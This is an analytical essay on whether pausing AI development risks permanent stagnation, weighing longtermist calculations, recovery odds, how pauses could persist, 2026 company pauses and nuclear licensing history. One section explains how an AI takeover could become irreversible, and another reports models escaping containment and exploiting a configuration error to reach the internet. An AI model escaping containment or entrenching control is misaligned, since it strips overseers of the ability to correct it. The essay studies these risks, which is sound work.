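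Bostrom (2003) set out this reasoning in "Astronomical Waste", which begins as an argument for developing technology faster. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. For minds simulated on computers, Bostrom estimates the loss at about 10^29 lives a second. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible seems bound to put faster technology ahead of almost everything else.

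Bostrom nevertheless concludes that the chance of settlement ever happening matters far more than its date, because galaxies last for billions of years and nothing people do now is likely to change the date by more than a few decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Suppose humanity has a billion years left, all equally valuable, and a 10 percent chance of losing them all. Its expected future is then 900 million years. Cutting the risk to 9 percent raises that to 910 million, and a delay of about 11 million years would cancel the gain. The table gives rounded figures for futures of different lengths, with the years of waiting counted as worthless.

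| Years humanity has left | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point | Cut in risk that justifies a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 years | 0.5 percentage points |
| 1 million | 10,000 years | 0.005 points |
| 1 billion | 10 million years | 0.000005 points |

A typical species lasts about a million years, so the conclusion holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. But it assumes that people in the distant future matter as much as people today. If the value of future years shrinks by 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only 100 years at today's value, and cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year.

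Besides losing time, a delay prolongs people's exposure to the background risk of irreversible catastrophe. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, it adds up to almost 5 percent over fifty years. Someone who takes the impersonal view should worry much more about that 5 percent than about the fifty lost years.

The phrase "astronomical waste" can cause confusion here. The encyclopedia entry *astronomical waste* notes that writers often use it for what extinction would destroy, although Bostrom coined it in his paper for the value lost through delay. These losses differ by a factor of millions.

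### The same future, sooner or later

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, turns this comparison into geometry. He draws a curve whose height is the value of human civilisation in a given year, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Someone who brings all progress forward by a year moves the whole curve one year to the left. Ord calls this an advancement. It removes one year at today's value from the beginning and, if humanity's end date stays the same, adds one year at the end:

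gain from an advancement ≈ (value per year at the end − value per year now) × years advanced

Suppose a year is worth 1 unit today, will soon be worth 10, and will stay there for a billion years. Bringing all progress forward by a year gains 9 units. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 1 percent of the future's total value, or 100 million units. A longer future makes survival proportionally more valuable but hardly changes the value of faster progress. For a species with a million years ahead of it, Ord considers a one-year advancement about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since advancing all progress by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive puts in over a year.

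Faster progress might also bring the end date forward. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable at the same time regardless of our technology, but a technology that kills everyone would come sooner if all technology came sooner. In that case, advancing progress by a year removes a year from the beginning of the future and adds nothing at the end, so it makes the future slightly worse, and a delay makes it slightly better. Ord notes that this can change if moving faster lets humanity skip some of the danger it would have faced in the meantime, an effect that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study.

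Many apparent improvements turn out to be advancements, because a discovery usually makes life better only until somebody else would have made it. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first people to plant crops probably did little more than make agriculture start earlier. Transformative AI could permanently speed up progress, but if somebody will build it within a decade or two anyway, a company that builds it first has only made that speed-up come sooner.

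Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future*, a critical review of MacAskill's book, reports a similar view of growth. MacAskill expects the economy to reach hard technological limits eventually, so faster growth would reach the same limits sooner. The reviewer complains that almost none of his arguments apply to changes lasting a few hundred years. That is a fair description of longtermist reasoning. Accelerationists can gain little from such reasoning, because earlier growth could matter a great deal for centuries and still be negligible compared with the whole future.

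Ord's geometric model is deliberately simple, and he warns that real attempts to speed up progress would advance some parts of it more than others. If better vaccines arrived before better bioweapons, for example, they could change humanity's chance of survival as well as the timing of progress. An accelerationist can therefore appeal to the long run, but has to show that AI would lower the risk of catastrophe or improve the values that eventually guide the world, rather than only bring about the same future sooner.

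### When the delay never ends

Bostrom's calculation covers only temporary delays. The loss from permanent stagnation grows with the length of the future, as the loss from extinction does. If civilisation produced 1 unit of value a year for a billion years instead of 10, it would lose 90 percent of the possible value. It would probably lose far more, because with a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year it would end long before then. Permanent stagnation therefore counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies early.

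The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists would judge a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years to be a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. The objection applies to anyone who treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, but a longtermist doesn't have to. In the example above, a safe plateau that lasted a billion years would still be worth a billion units, while extinction would be worth nothing. Whether the plateau is a catastrophe depends on how much better than today life could become, and on whether a larger population makes the world better. People who doubt that trillions of extra lives would be an improvement have much less reason to fear a plateau, provided that it is peaceful.

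A pause in AI development that reduces the risk of catastrophe can still be a mistake if it might lead to permanent stagnation. Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that a pause would cut this to 15 percent but has a 10 percent chance of leading to lasting stagnation. If civilisation never recovers from the stagnation, the pause lowers the chance of a good future from 80 percent to 76.5 percent. If a stagnant civilisation has a two-in-three chance of growing again, and then builds AI at the lower risk, the pause raises the chance of a good future from 80 percent to about 82 percent. With these figures, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of recovery is above 41 percent.

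### Why growth might restart

MacAskill expects a stagnant world to recover in the end. He argues in the notes to What We Owe The Future that cultures keep changing over thousands of years, and that one will eventually restart growth. A single region with large families, good universities and a taste for novelty would be enough, even if it didn't persuade other cultures to follow.

Past periods of stagnation roughly fit this picture. A Happier World, a video series that summarises MacAskill's What We Owe The Future, describes how living standards in ancient Greece rose between 800 and 300 BC and then levelled off under Macedonian and Roman rule. Science in the Islamic world slowed after its golden age. Scholars disagree about when and how sharply, but the book's notes place the start of a marked slowdown between 1200 and 1400. The notes also report that Ottoman presses printed about 50,000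 books in the eighteenth century, while European presses printed about a billion.

Rapid growth resumed in a different region. Europeans learned algebra and the decimal number system from Arabic books and built on both. This recovery offers less reassurance about a worldwide plateau, because no other region would still be making progress.

Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how societies might recover from a collapse, estimated how long recovery would take in a severe case, where the survivors of a global disaster lose both industry and farming. She takes the time people needed to industrialise the first time and divides it by between 3 and 90, because the survivors would have books, scrap metal, engines to take apart and perhaps some of our institutions. Her best guess is that they would industrialise again within 100 to 3,700 years. If the British industrial revolution was a rare stroke of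 luck, she gives a range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

A civilisation that had only stopped growing would be much better placed, because its people would still be running the factories. However, Rodriguez's figures come from a rough draft that she wrote between 2019 and 2020 and later published with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She now considers stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

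Rodriguez also asks whether survivors might reject technology on principle, perhaps because it had caused the disaster. She finds this hard to believe, because every group would have to keep to the agreement for thousands of years, while anyone who broke it would benefit immediately. Even genetically modified crops, which 26 countries had banned, remained legal in most of the world.

However, part of this argument applies only after a collapse. Rodriguez points out that forcing the whole world to give up technology would require advanced weapons and surveillance. The survivors she describes wouldn't have these, but a world that froze at today's level would. MacAskill's argument has a similar gap. He assumes that a stagnant civilisation would not have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, because AGI would prevent stagnation. He thinks advanced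 AI is the main thing that could fix one set of values in place for ever. A freeze that stopped new research but left the police with capable AI systems could make cultural change slower than it has ever been.

### Why it might not

In a world with a shrinking population, recovery can get harder over time. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears argue that nothing will automatically bring birth rates back up to two children per couple. *depopulation and longtermism*, a chapter that condenses arguments from their book *After the Spike*, bases this claim on demographic research, history and economic theory. Over the long run, the population would fall exponentially. At 1 percent a year, it would shrink from 10 billion to 100 million in about 460 years and to 10 million in about 690.

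Geruso and Spears (2023) warn in *Longtermism and Population* that if the world's population became very small, it might not take a huge disaster to end humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed 99 percent of people would leave 100 million survivors in a world of 10 billion, but only 100,000 in a world of 10 million.

A single community with large families could still reverse the decline if its children kept its way of life. But phones and television spread a worldwide culture that makes it harder for such communities to avoid the influences that lowered fertility in Iran, Italy and South Korea. Mass education and reliable contraception are too recent for anyone to know how long a group can resist them.

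A small population may also lose knowledge and skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. According to the account quoted in MacAskill's notes, its people gradually lost complex tools, had stopped making bone tools by about 3,500 years ago, and gave up eating fish. In a small group, few pupils surpass their teachers, so skills decay from one generation to the next. Written records would help a modern population, but a manual for a chip factory is of little use without people who have worked in one. Jones's model of a shrinking population does not include this danger.

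A long plateau would also use up resources that people might need after a collapse. Coal near the surface is the best example, because early industry ran on coal and people can dig it up with simple tools. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, the surface reserves remaining in 2010 held about 7,800 exajoules, slightly more than the energy the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One mine in Wyoming holds more than half as much energy as the whole world used between 1800 and 1850. But the world now burns roughly 160 exajoules of coal a year, so if all of it came from the surface, those reserves would last about half a century.

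Running out of easily accessible coal would matter little unless stagnation led to collapse. Even then, it would be more likely to slow a second industrial revolution than to prevent one. Brazil and Argentina industrialised mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, though they could buy machines from countries that had used coal. Survivors could also burn charcoal.

### A race between recovery and catastrophe

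How likely recovery is depends on whether it comes before something worse. If a stagnant civilisation has a constant chance r of starting to grow again each year and a constant chance h of an existential catastrophe, then

chance that recovery comes first = r / (r + h)

If the recovery rate r is 0.2 percent and the hazard rate h is 0.1 percent, recovery comes before catastrophe 67 percent of the time. If h is 0.01 percent, that figure rises to 95 percent.

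| Yearly chance of leaving stagnation | Average wait if nothing goes wrong | Recovery first, hazard 0.1% | Recovery first, hazard 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 91% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 67% | 95% |
| 0.02% | 5,000 years | 17% | 67% |
| 0.002% | 50,000 years | 2% | 17% |

The odds that a stagnant civilisation recovers before a catastrophe depend only on the ratio between its yearly chances of recovery and of catastrophe. The lower the risk of catastrophe, the longer it can take to recover. Scrapping nuclear warheads would therefore protect against permanent stagnation nearly as well as finding a way to restart growth, and it would help even if growth never stopped.

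Nobody can measure r, and history offers only weak evidence about it. Some historians think that China came close to an industrial revolution under the Song dynasty, before it stalled in the thirteenth century. Britain industrialised about 500 years later, which corresponds to an r of 0.2 percent a year. But others say the same of the Roman Empire in the first century, about 1,700 years before Britain industrialised. A wait of that length lowers the chance of recovery to 37 percent at the higher hazard and 85 percent at the lower. Both gaps also come from a time when there were many separate civilisations and humanity had hardly any way to destroy itself.

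The formula overstates the odds of recovery if the annual chance of recovery shrinks as populations fall, skills are lost and habits become harder to change. If that chance starts at 0.2 percent and halves every 200 years, the civilisation has only a 44 percent chance of ever growing again, even with no hazard at all. The formula understates the odds if people use the period of stagnation to make the world safer, since a falling hazard leaves more time for recovery.

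Recovery would not undo all the harm. A civilisation that started growing again would still face the dangers of new technology, as MacAskill points out in his notes, so the risk it ran while stagnant adds to the risk from that technology. Its values might also be better or worse than ours.

If the stagnation had ended in collapse, the survivors would have reason to raise their estimate of the risk of another. MacAskill gives the example of a person who is 90 percent sure that a civilisation at our level has a 1 percent chance of collapsing within a century, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is really 40 percent. This person's overall estimate of the risk is about 5 percent. After seeing one collapse, they should put the chance of a second, once people have returned to the same level, at about 33 percent. To recover, the survivors would therefore have to rebuild and then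 get past the level at which the old civilisation failed.

### Which AI catastrophes would be permanent

If stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe only when nobody can escape it, the same standard should apply to disasters involving AI, and many would not meet it. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and power stations for a month could kill huge numbers of people, but engineers would repair the damage. A financial crash caused by trading programs, or a war that started because an AI system misread a radar signal, might set the world back decades. Rodriguez's estimates suggest that humanity could recover even from a virus designed with AI's help that killed most people, though a small enough group of survivors might die out.

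Human extinction is permanent, and an AI takeover might be too, even if it spared everyone. People have usually got rid of tyrants by outliving them or by persuading their soldiers to change sides. An AI system could copy itself, run for as long as it had working hardware, and rely on machines that never changed sides. No dynasty has managed to ensure that its heirs shared its goals, but an AI system could check each new copy to make sure nothing had changed.

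Whether people could reverse an AI takeover would depend on when it happened. Computer chips wear out, and at present people mine the metals, run the factories and repair the power lines. A system that seized control today would need human cooperation to last a decade, so people could bargain with it and might regain control. A takeover a decade or two later could be permanent if robots could do all that work by then, because the system would no longer need people.

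A dictatorship run by people with AI's help would be somewhere in between. The ruler would still grow old, unless AI cured ageing, and rivals could fight over the succession. But automated surveillance and soldiers would remove two of the usual reasons such regimes fall, namely that informers miss things and troops refuse to shoot.

These differences change the risk estimate, because people who estimate the risk from AI often lump all the outcomes together. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, with 12 points for extinction or a permanent takeover and 8 points for disasters from which humanity would recover four times out of five. The chance of losing the long-run future is then 12 points plus a fifth of 8, or 13.6 percent. An accelerationist can fairly insist on this correction but must also apply it to stagnation. If humanity would probably recover from a freeze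 too, most of the long-run case against a pause disappears.

AI takeover still looks harder to reverse than a freeze. A freeze needs constant enforcement by people who disagree, retire and die, and each new generation can end it. After a successful takeover, the AI in charge would be able to stop people from reversing it. This is a reason to fear a takeover more than an equally likely freeze, but it isn't evidence of how likely either is.

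### Whether AI successors would make up for the loss

Barnett, whose case for acceleration rests mainly on people alive today, also attacks the longtermist case for delay on its own terms. He argues that AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could go on to settle the galaxy, perhaps in the trillions, whereas nothing of value would follow an asteroid that destroyed all complex life. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally should therefore count as lost only the difference in value between a human future and an AI future. Barnett argues that treating the entire future as lost assumes AI successors would be worth almost nothing, and he suspects this assumption comes from a preference for our own species.

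Barnett does not think human extinction would be acceptable, since it would be a disaster for the people who died. But every generation dies and leaves the world to others, and he doesn't see why it should matter so much, from an impartial point of view, whether those others are biological. He accepts that a utilitarian could still favour delay by showing that AI systems would feel nothing, or would pursue worse goals than people, but he complains that advocates of delay rarely produce evidence for either claim.

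One reply is that AI systems might have no experiences, in which case a civilisation of them could build great cities where nobody enjoyed anything. Barnett points out that many longtermists think consciousness depends on how a mind processes information, not on what it is made of. If they are right, advanced AI could well be conscious. But that theory is one of several, and even if it is true, a system that pursues goals skilfully might not process information in the way consciousness requires.

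Critics also deny that AI successors are like our grandchildren. Children share most of their parents' genes and grow up in their culture, so they usually care about love, friendship, beauty and fairness. An AI system that killed everyone would have shown that it did not share some of those concerns. Barnett answers that developers train AI on human writing, so its values may not be as alien as critics suppose. This is a reasonable argument about AI in general, but it is less convincing about systems that would take over by force.

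Some people simply value humanity's survival and don't accept that this is a prejudice. Others argue that each generation holds the world partly in trust and has no right to give away what its descendants would inherit. Barnett compares a preference for the human species to a nationalism that puts the nation above the people in it. He also imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone has a hundred happy years, followed by a painless end and colonisation by sentient aliens. In the second, two hellish years are followed by new humans. He guesses that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the example is so lopsided that it shows only that other considerations can outweigh the survival of the species.

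Barnett's challenge changes the longtermist arithmetic less than it seems to. Let w be the expected value of an AI-controlled future as a share of a human-controlled one. In a future of a billion years, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years if w is zero, a million years if w is 0.9, and 100,000 years if w is 0.99. Barnett therefore needs the two futures to be almost exactly equal in expectation, or the AI future to be better. He treats them as roughly equal because an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than ours, and he suspends judgement about which. But uncertainty does not make the two possibilities cancel out. Many of the goals an AI could have would produce nothing of value, and few would produce more value than people could with AI's help.

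If Barnett were right about w, a permanent freeze would be worse than a takeover in the long run, because it would prevent both human and AI civilisations from spreading. That would be a strong reason to avoid a permanent freeze, but a weak reason to avoid a temporary delay. During a fifty-year delay, people could study whether AI systems were conscious and what they valued, and could still create as many as they liked afterwards. After a takeover, people could not regain control if the AI systems turned out to feel nothing.

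## How an AI pause could become permanent

Few people want to ban advanced AI forever, but Bostrom worries that governments could end up doing so by introducing a short moratorium to let safety work catch up, then repeatedly extending it. Several mechanisms could cause this, though some explain a delay of decades better than a permanent one.

### Why the restart date might keep moving

The simplest mechanism is procrastination. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, where people care much more about a short delay now than about an equally short one in the distant future.

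Suppose that launching superintelligence causes 10 units of fear and danger on the day and brings 15 units of benefit a year later. A government divides the value of any event by one plus the number of years until it happens. Ten years ahead, the fear and danger count as 0.91 and the benefit as 1.25, so the government plans to launch. When the day comes, the fear and danger count as 10 and the benefit as only 7.5, so the government picks a new date ten years away, and the same thing happens again.

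A launch can also be delayed without anyone being inconsistent, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Suppose each member of a committee has a 0.2 percent chance of dying in the coming year, roughly the rate for people in their early forties in a rich country. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's basic formula the committee would wait almost 27 years, until the risk was down to 1.2 percent, while the average person would wait 8 months. The original members would want to launch sooner as they aged, but by then younger people would have replaced them. The delay would still end, because under the formula such a committee would wait forever only if safety research stalled while a launch was still very dangerous.

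Officials also get more blame for accidents than for lost benefits. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs his agency had approved but, as far as he could find, none on its failure to approve one. For people now living, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts extinction risk by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, delay stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 8 percent. An agency that gave deaths from delay a tenth of their proper weight would wait until the risk fell to 0.8 percent, which would take another 22 years.

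The safety standards for ending a pause could be impossible to meet. Bostrom thinks that allowing superintelligence once it is safe enough might in theory be better than banning it, but that precise criteria would be hard to write. In his model of safety testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If researchers tested it each time they cut the risk by a fifth, they would run about 13 tests while reducing the risk from 20 to 1 percent. But an agency that relied only on such tests would need about 300 passes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 percent.

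Stigma against developing superintelligence could outlast the evidence that caused it. Bostrom expects a moratorium to be easier to lift if officials introduced it for practical reasons than if a mass movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Stigma could also deter students from entering the field, and if they avoided it for twenty years, few people would be left who could judge whether a new system was safe.

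Finally, a ban creates jobs for inspectors, analysts and lawyers, and governments would ask many of the same people whether the ban was still necessary. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government gained powers in each emergency and never gave all of them back. Companies can also come to benefit from a ban. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Dario Amodei's proposals for regulating AI, quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. A company that could keep selling its current models while nobody was allowed to build better ones would have little reason to want the ban to end.

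### Three kinds of pause

These mechanisms matter most when a single authority decides whether and when AI development resumes. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination, and he distinguishes three kinds of pause that leave different amounts of competition.

In the first, a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop as well. It requires no regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, but it is short. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

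A national moratorium can last longer than one company's pause because domestic rivals have to stop too. If the United States stopped and China kept its present pace, China would catch up within about a year. That would put pressure on Congress to lift the moratorium but would not force it to. A legislature can leave a ban in place long after it has stopped serving its purpose.

Bostrom considers an international prohibition the kind of pause most likely to lead to permanent abandonment of advanced AI, since development could not continue anywhere else. It could end if countries agreed to lift it, or if one withdrew or cheated. He sees fewer dangers in a deal between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

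### What would break a pause

Cheaper computing would make any ban harder to enforce. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and that the price of computing power halves every two and a half years. After ten years, the same run would cost about $60 million. If algorithms also kept tripling in efficiency every year, it would cost about $1,000. The second figure is unrealistic under a strict ban, because many algorithmic improvements come from experiments on the large machines that the ban would shut down. But it helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research on algorithms as well as the computing infrastructure.

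Bostrom warns that if a pause ended this way, AI could advance in a sudden leap, with little chance for people to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause would hold until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware and no government could control it.

Military demand might end a pause on military AI but not on civilian AI. One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the armed forces. Medical AI could then be frozen permanently while weapons development continued with less public oversight.

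Patients and voters can push to loosen restrictions. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency soon created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases. But those patients knew which drugs they wanted, while people who would benefit from an undiscovered cure have nothing specific to demand. A pause would therefore meet more resistance if it began after AI had produced some important cures.

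### The dilemma of a strict pause

A pause is only useful if it can withstand pressure from rivals, armies and impatient voters, but the same pressure would end a pause that had outlived its purpose. The table assumes that nobody ever lifts the pause deliberately and that it has the same chance of breaking down each year.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Still in force after 10 years | Still in force after 100 years | Average length |
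|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Almost 0% | 5 years |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 20 years |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 1,000 years |

Someone who wants to be 90 percent sure of getting ten years for safety research needs a pause regime with about a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year. If left alone, that regime has more than a one-in-three chance of lasting a century. A weaker regime would be less likely to become permanent, but it might collapse before the research was finished. Bostrom also warns that development would meanwhile continue in the least cooperative countries.

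Governments could avoid the dilemma by reliably lifting a strict ban once the reason for it was gone. The risk of a permanent freeze therefore depends heavily on a proposal's terms for ending the ban.

### What current proposals say about ending

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration. In their book, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to Bostrom, they also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the eventual transition to superintelligence. The ban would then last at least a generation, because the team members would have to be born and reach adulthood.

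The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. It sets no end date and does not say who would decide whether these conditions had been met. If a quarter of the relevant scientists believed that no superintelligence could ever be safe, some people would say there was no consensus, however good the evidence became.

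Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it for safety work. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

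Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't suggest specific thresholds. Unless the law limited the number of extensions, an agency that feared blame could keep extending the wait for years.

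OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, so it accepts a permanent limit in principle. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

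None of these plans settles whether an indefinite pause would be good if everyone joined. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to answer that question directly. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would be a much weaker reason if China stopped too. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply.

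### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed some of their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives further details. OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, and *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

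KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns. Anthropic then delayed its next model, though *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public.

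| What the company stopped | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | August | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | August | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | September | Ended on 1 October after 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | No known end date |
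| Anthropic: early training of its next model | November | Due to start in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | November | No fixed end date |

OpenAI's training pauses were all short, and none showed any sign of becoming permanent. One would expect this when a company stops alone, because its rivals keep working. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. These pauses are little evidence of whether a worldwide ban would become permanent, since no rival would be moving ahead under one.

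If anything, they suggest that companies acting alone may restart too soon. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws the agents found, but it decided for itself when to resume. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

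Anthropic's delay should last at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. The company has used the time to move staff to safety work and says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. It has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors. However, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected a long or ruinous pause.

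Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about as much as the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during each wait.

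### Building an end into a pause

An expiry date would make a ban lapse unless legislators voted to renew it. How much this helps depends on whether renewal becomes routine. If a ban comes up for renewal every two years and has an 80 percent chance of being renewed each time, it has only a 0.5 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If the chance of renewal is 98 percent, the chance of lasting fifty years rises to 62 percent. Congress repeatedly renewed temporary surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act, and the last of them lapsed only in 2020.

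A ban with an expiry date can also end too early. Companies that expected a ban to end in 2030 could stockpile chips and start very large training runs as soon as it ended, whether or not safety research had succeeded. A gradual restart, with limits on computing power that rose each year, would reduce this danger but require inspectors to stay longer.

Restart criteria link the end of a pause to evidence. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, where a model that reached a given capability level would have to show specific safety properties before advancing. This only works if people can measure both capability and safety. OpenAI wants to set its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies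 and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. If legislators made the criteria strict enough to prevent gaming, even honest companies might be unable to meet them.

Governments could also have a body separate from the inspectorate decide whether to restart development, so that the people deciding would not lose their jobs when the ban ended. They could require this body to publish a yearly estimate of the deaths and illnesses caused by delay, which would make the lost benefits harder to ignore. The body would still depend on the inspectors for information, and any estimate of what an unbuilt AI would have cured would be open to dispute.

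Exemptions for medical AI would make a long pause less harmful, but they would also remove some of the pressure to end it. Patients already getting new drugs from specialised systems would have less reason to campaign for superintelligence. If companies could train powerful general models by calling the work medical research, the exemptions would make the pause ineffective.

Legislators could combine the two main remedies by making a pause end on a set date unless the agency showed that a specified danger remained. But the tests in Bostrom's model can rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and with tests that weak, the agency might be unable to prove a real danger. If companies had to prove safety instead, they might fail even if their systems were safe. Until tests improve, whether such a pause ends too early or too late will depend largely on who has the burden of proof.

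## What past technology bans and licensing regimes show

Andreessen believes fear stopped nuclear power in the United States and could do the same to AI. Nuclear power is the best-known precedent for a permanent freeze, but governments and scientists have restricted many other technologies, and some of those restrictions ended within months.

### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States has licensed nuclear power and never banned it. Since 1954, federal law has required a licence for every civilian reactor, first from the Atomic Energy Commission and since 1975 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress meant the requirement to let the industry grow safely. It has no end date.

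Reactor licensing stopped twice in the 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the commission had to examine each reactor's environmental effects far more thoroughly. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, licensing then halted for two years. It halted again for about a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Even after licensing resumed, the industry did not recover. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for three decades.

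The main reason was cost. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. For a typical large reactor of a million kilowatts, that is a rise from $1 billion to $9 billion. French costs rose much less. Construction in the United States also slowed. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely needed 150 to 200.

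### How much regulation was to blame

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, assembled the main cost dataset. Nordhaus uses it in his Breakthrough Institute essay to argue that costs jumped twice, each time after a major rule change. Reactors completed after the Calvert Cliffs changes cost about 25 percent more than earlier ones. Those under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of their predecessors.

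If regulation entirely caused both jumps, it multiplied costs by 3.5. Costs rose about ninefold from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, so other factors probably contributed too, though the ninefold figure compares some of the cheapest plants with some of the most expensive.

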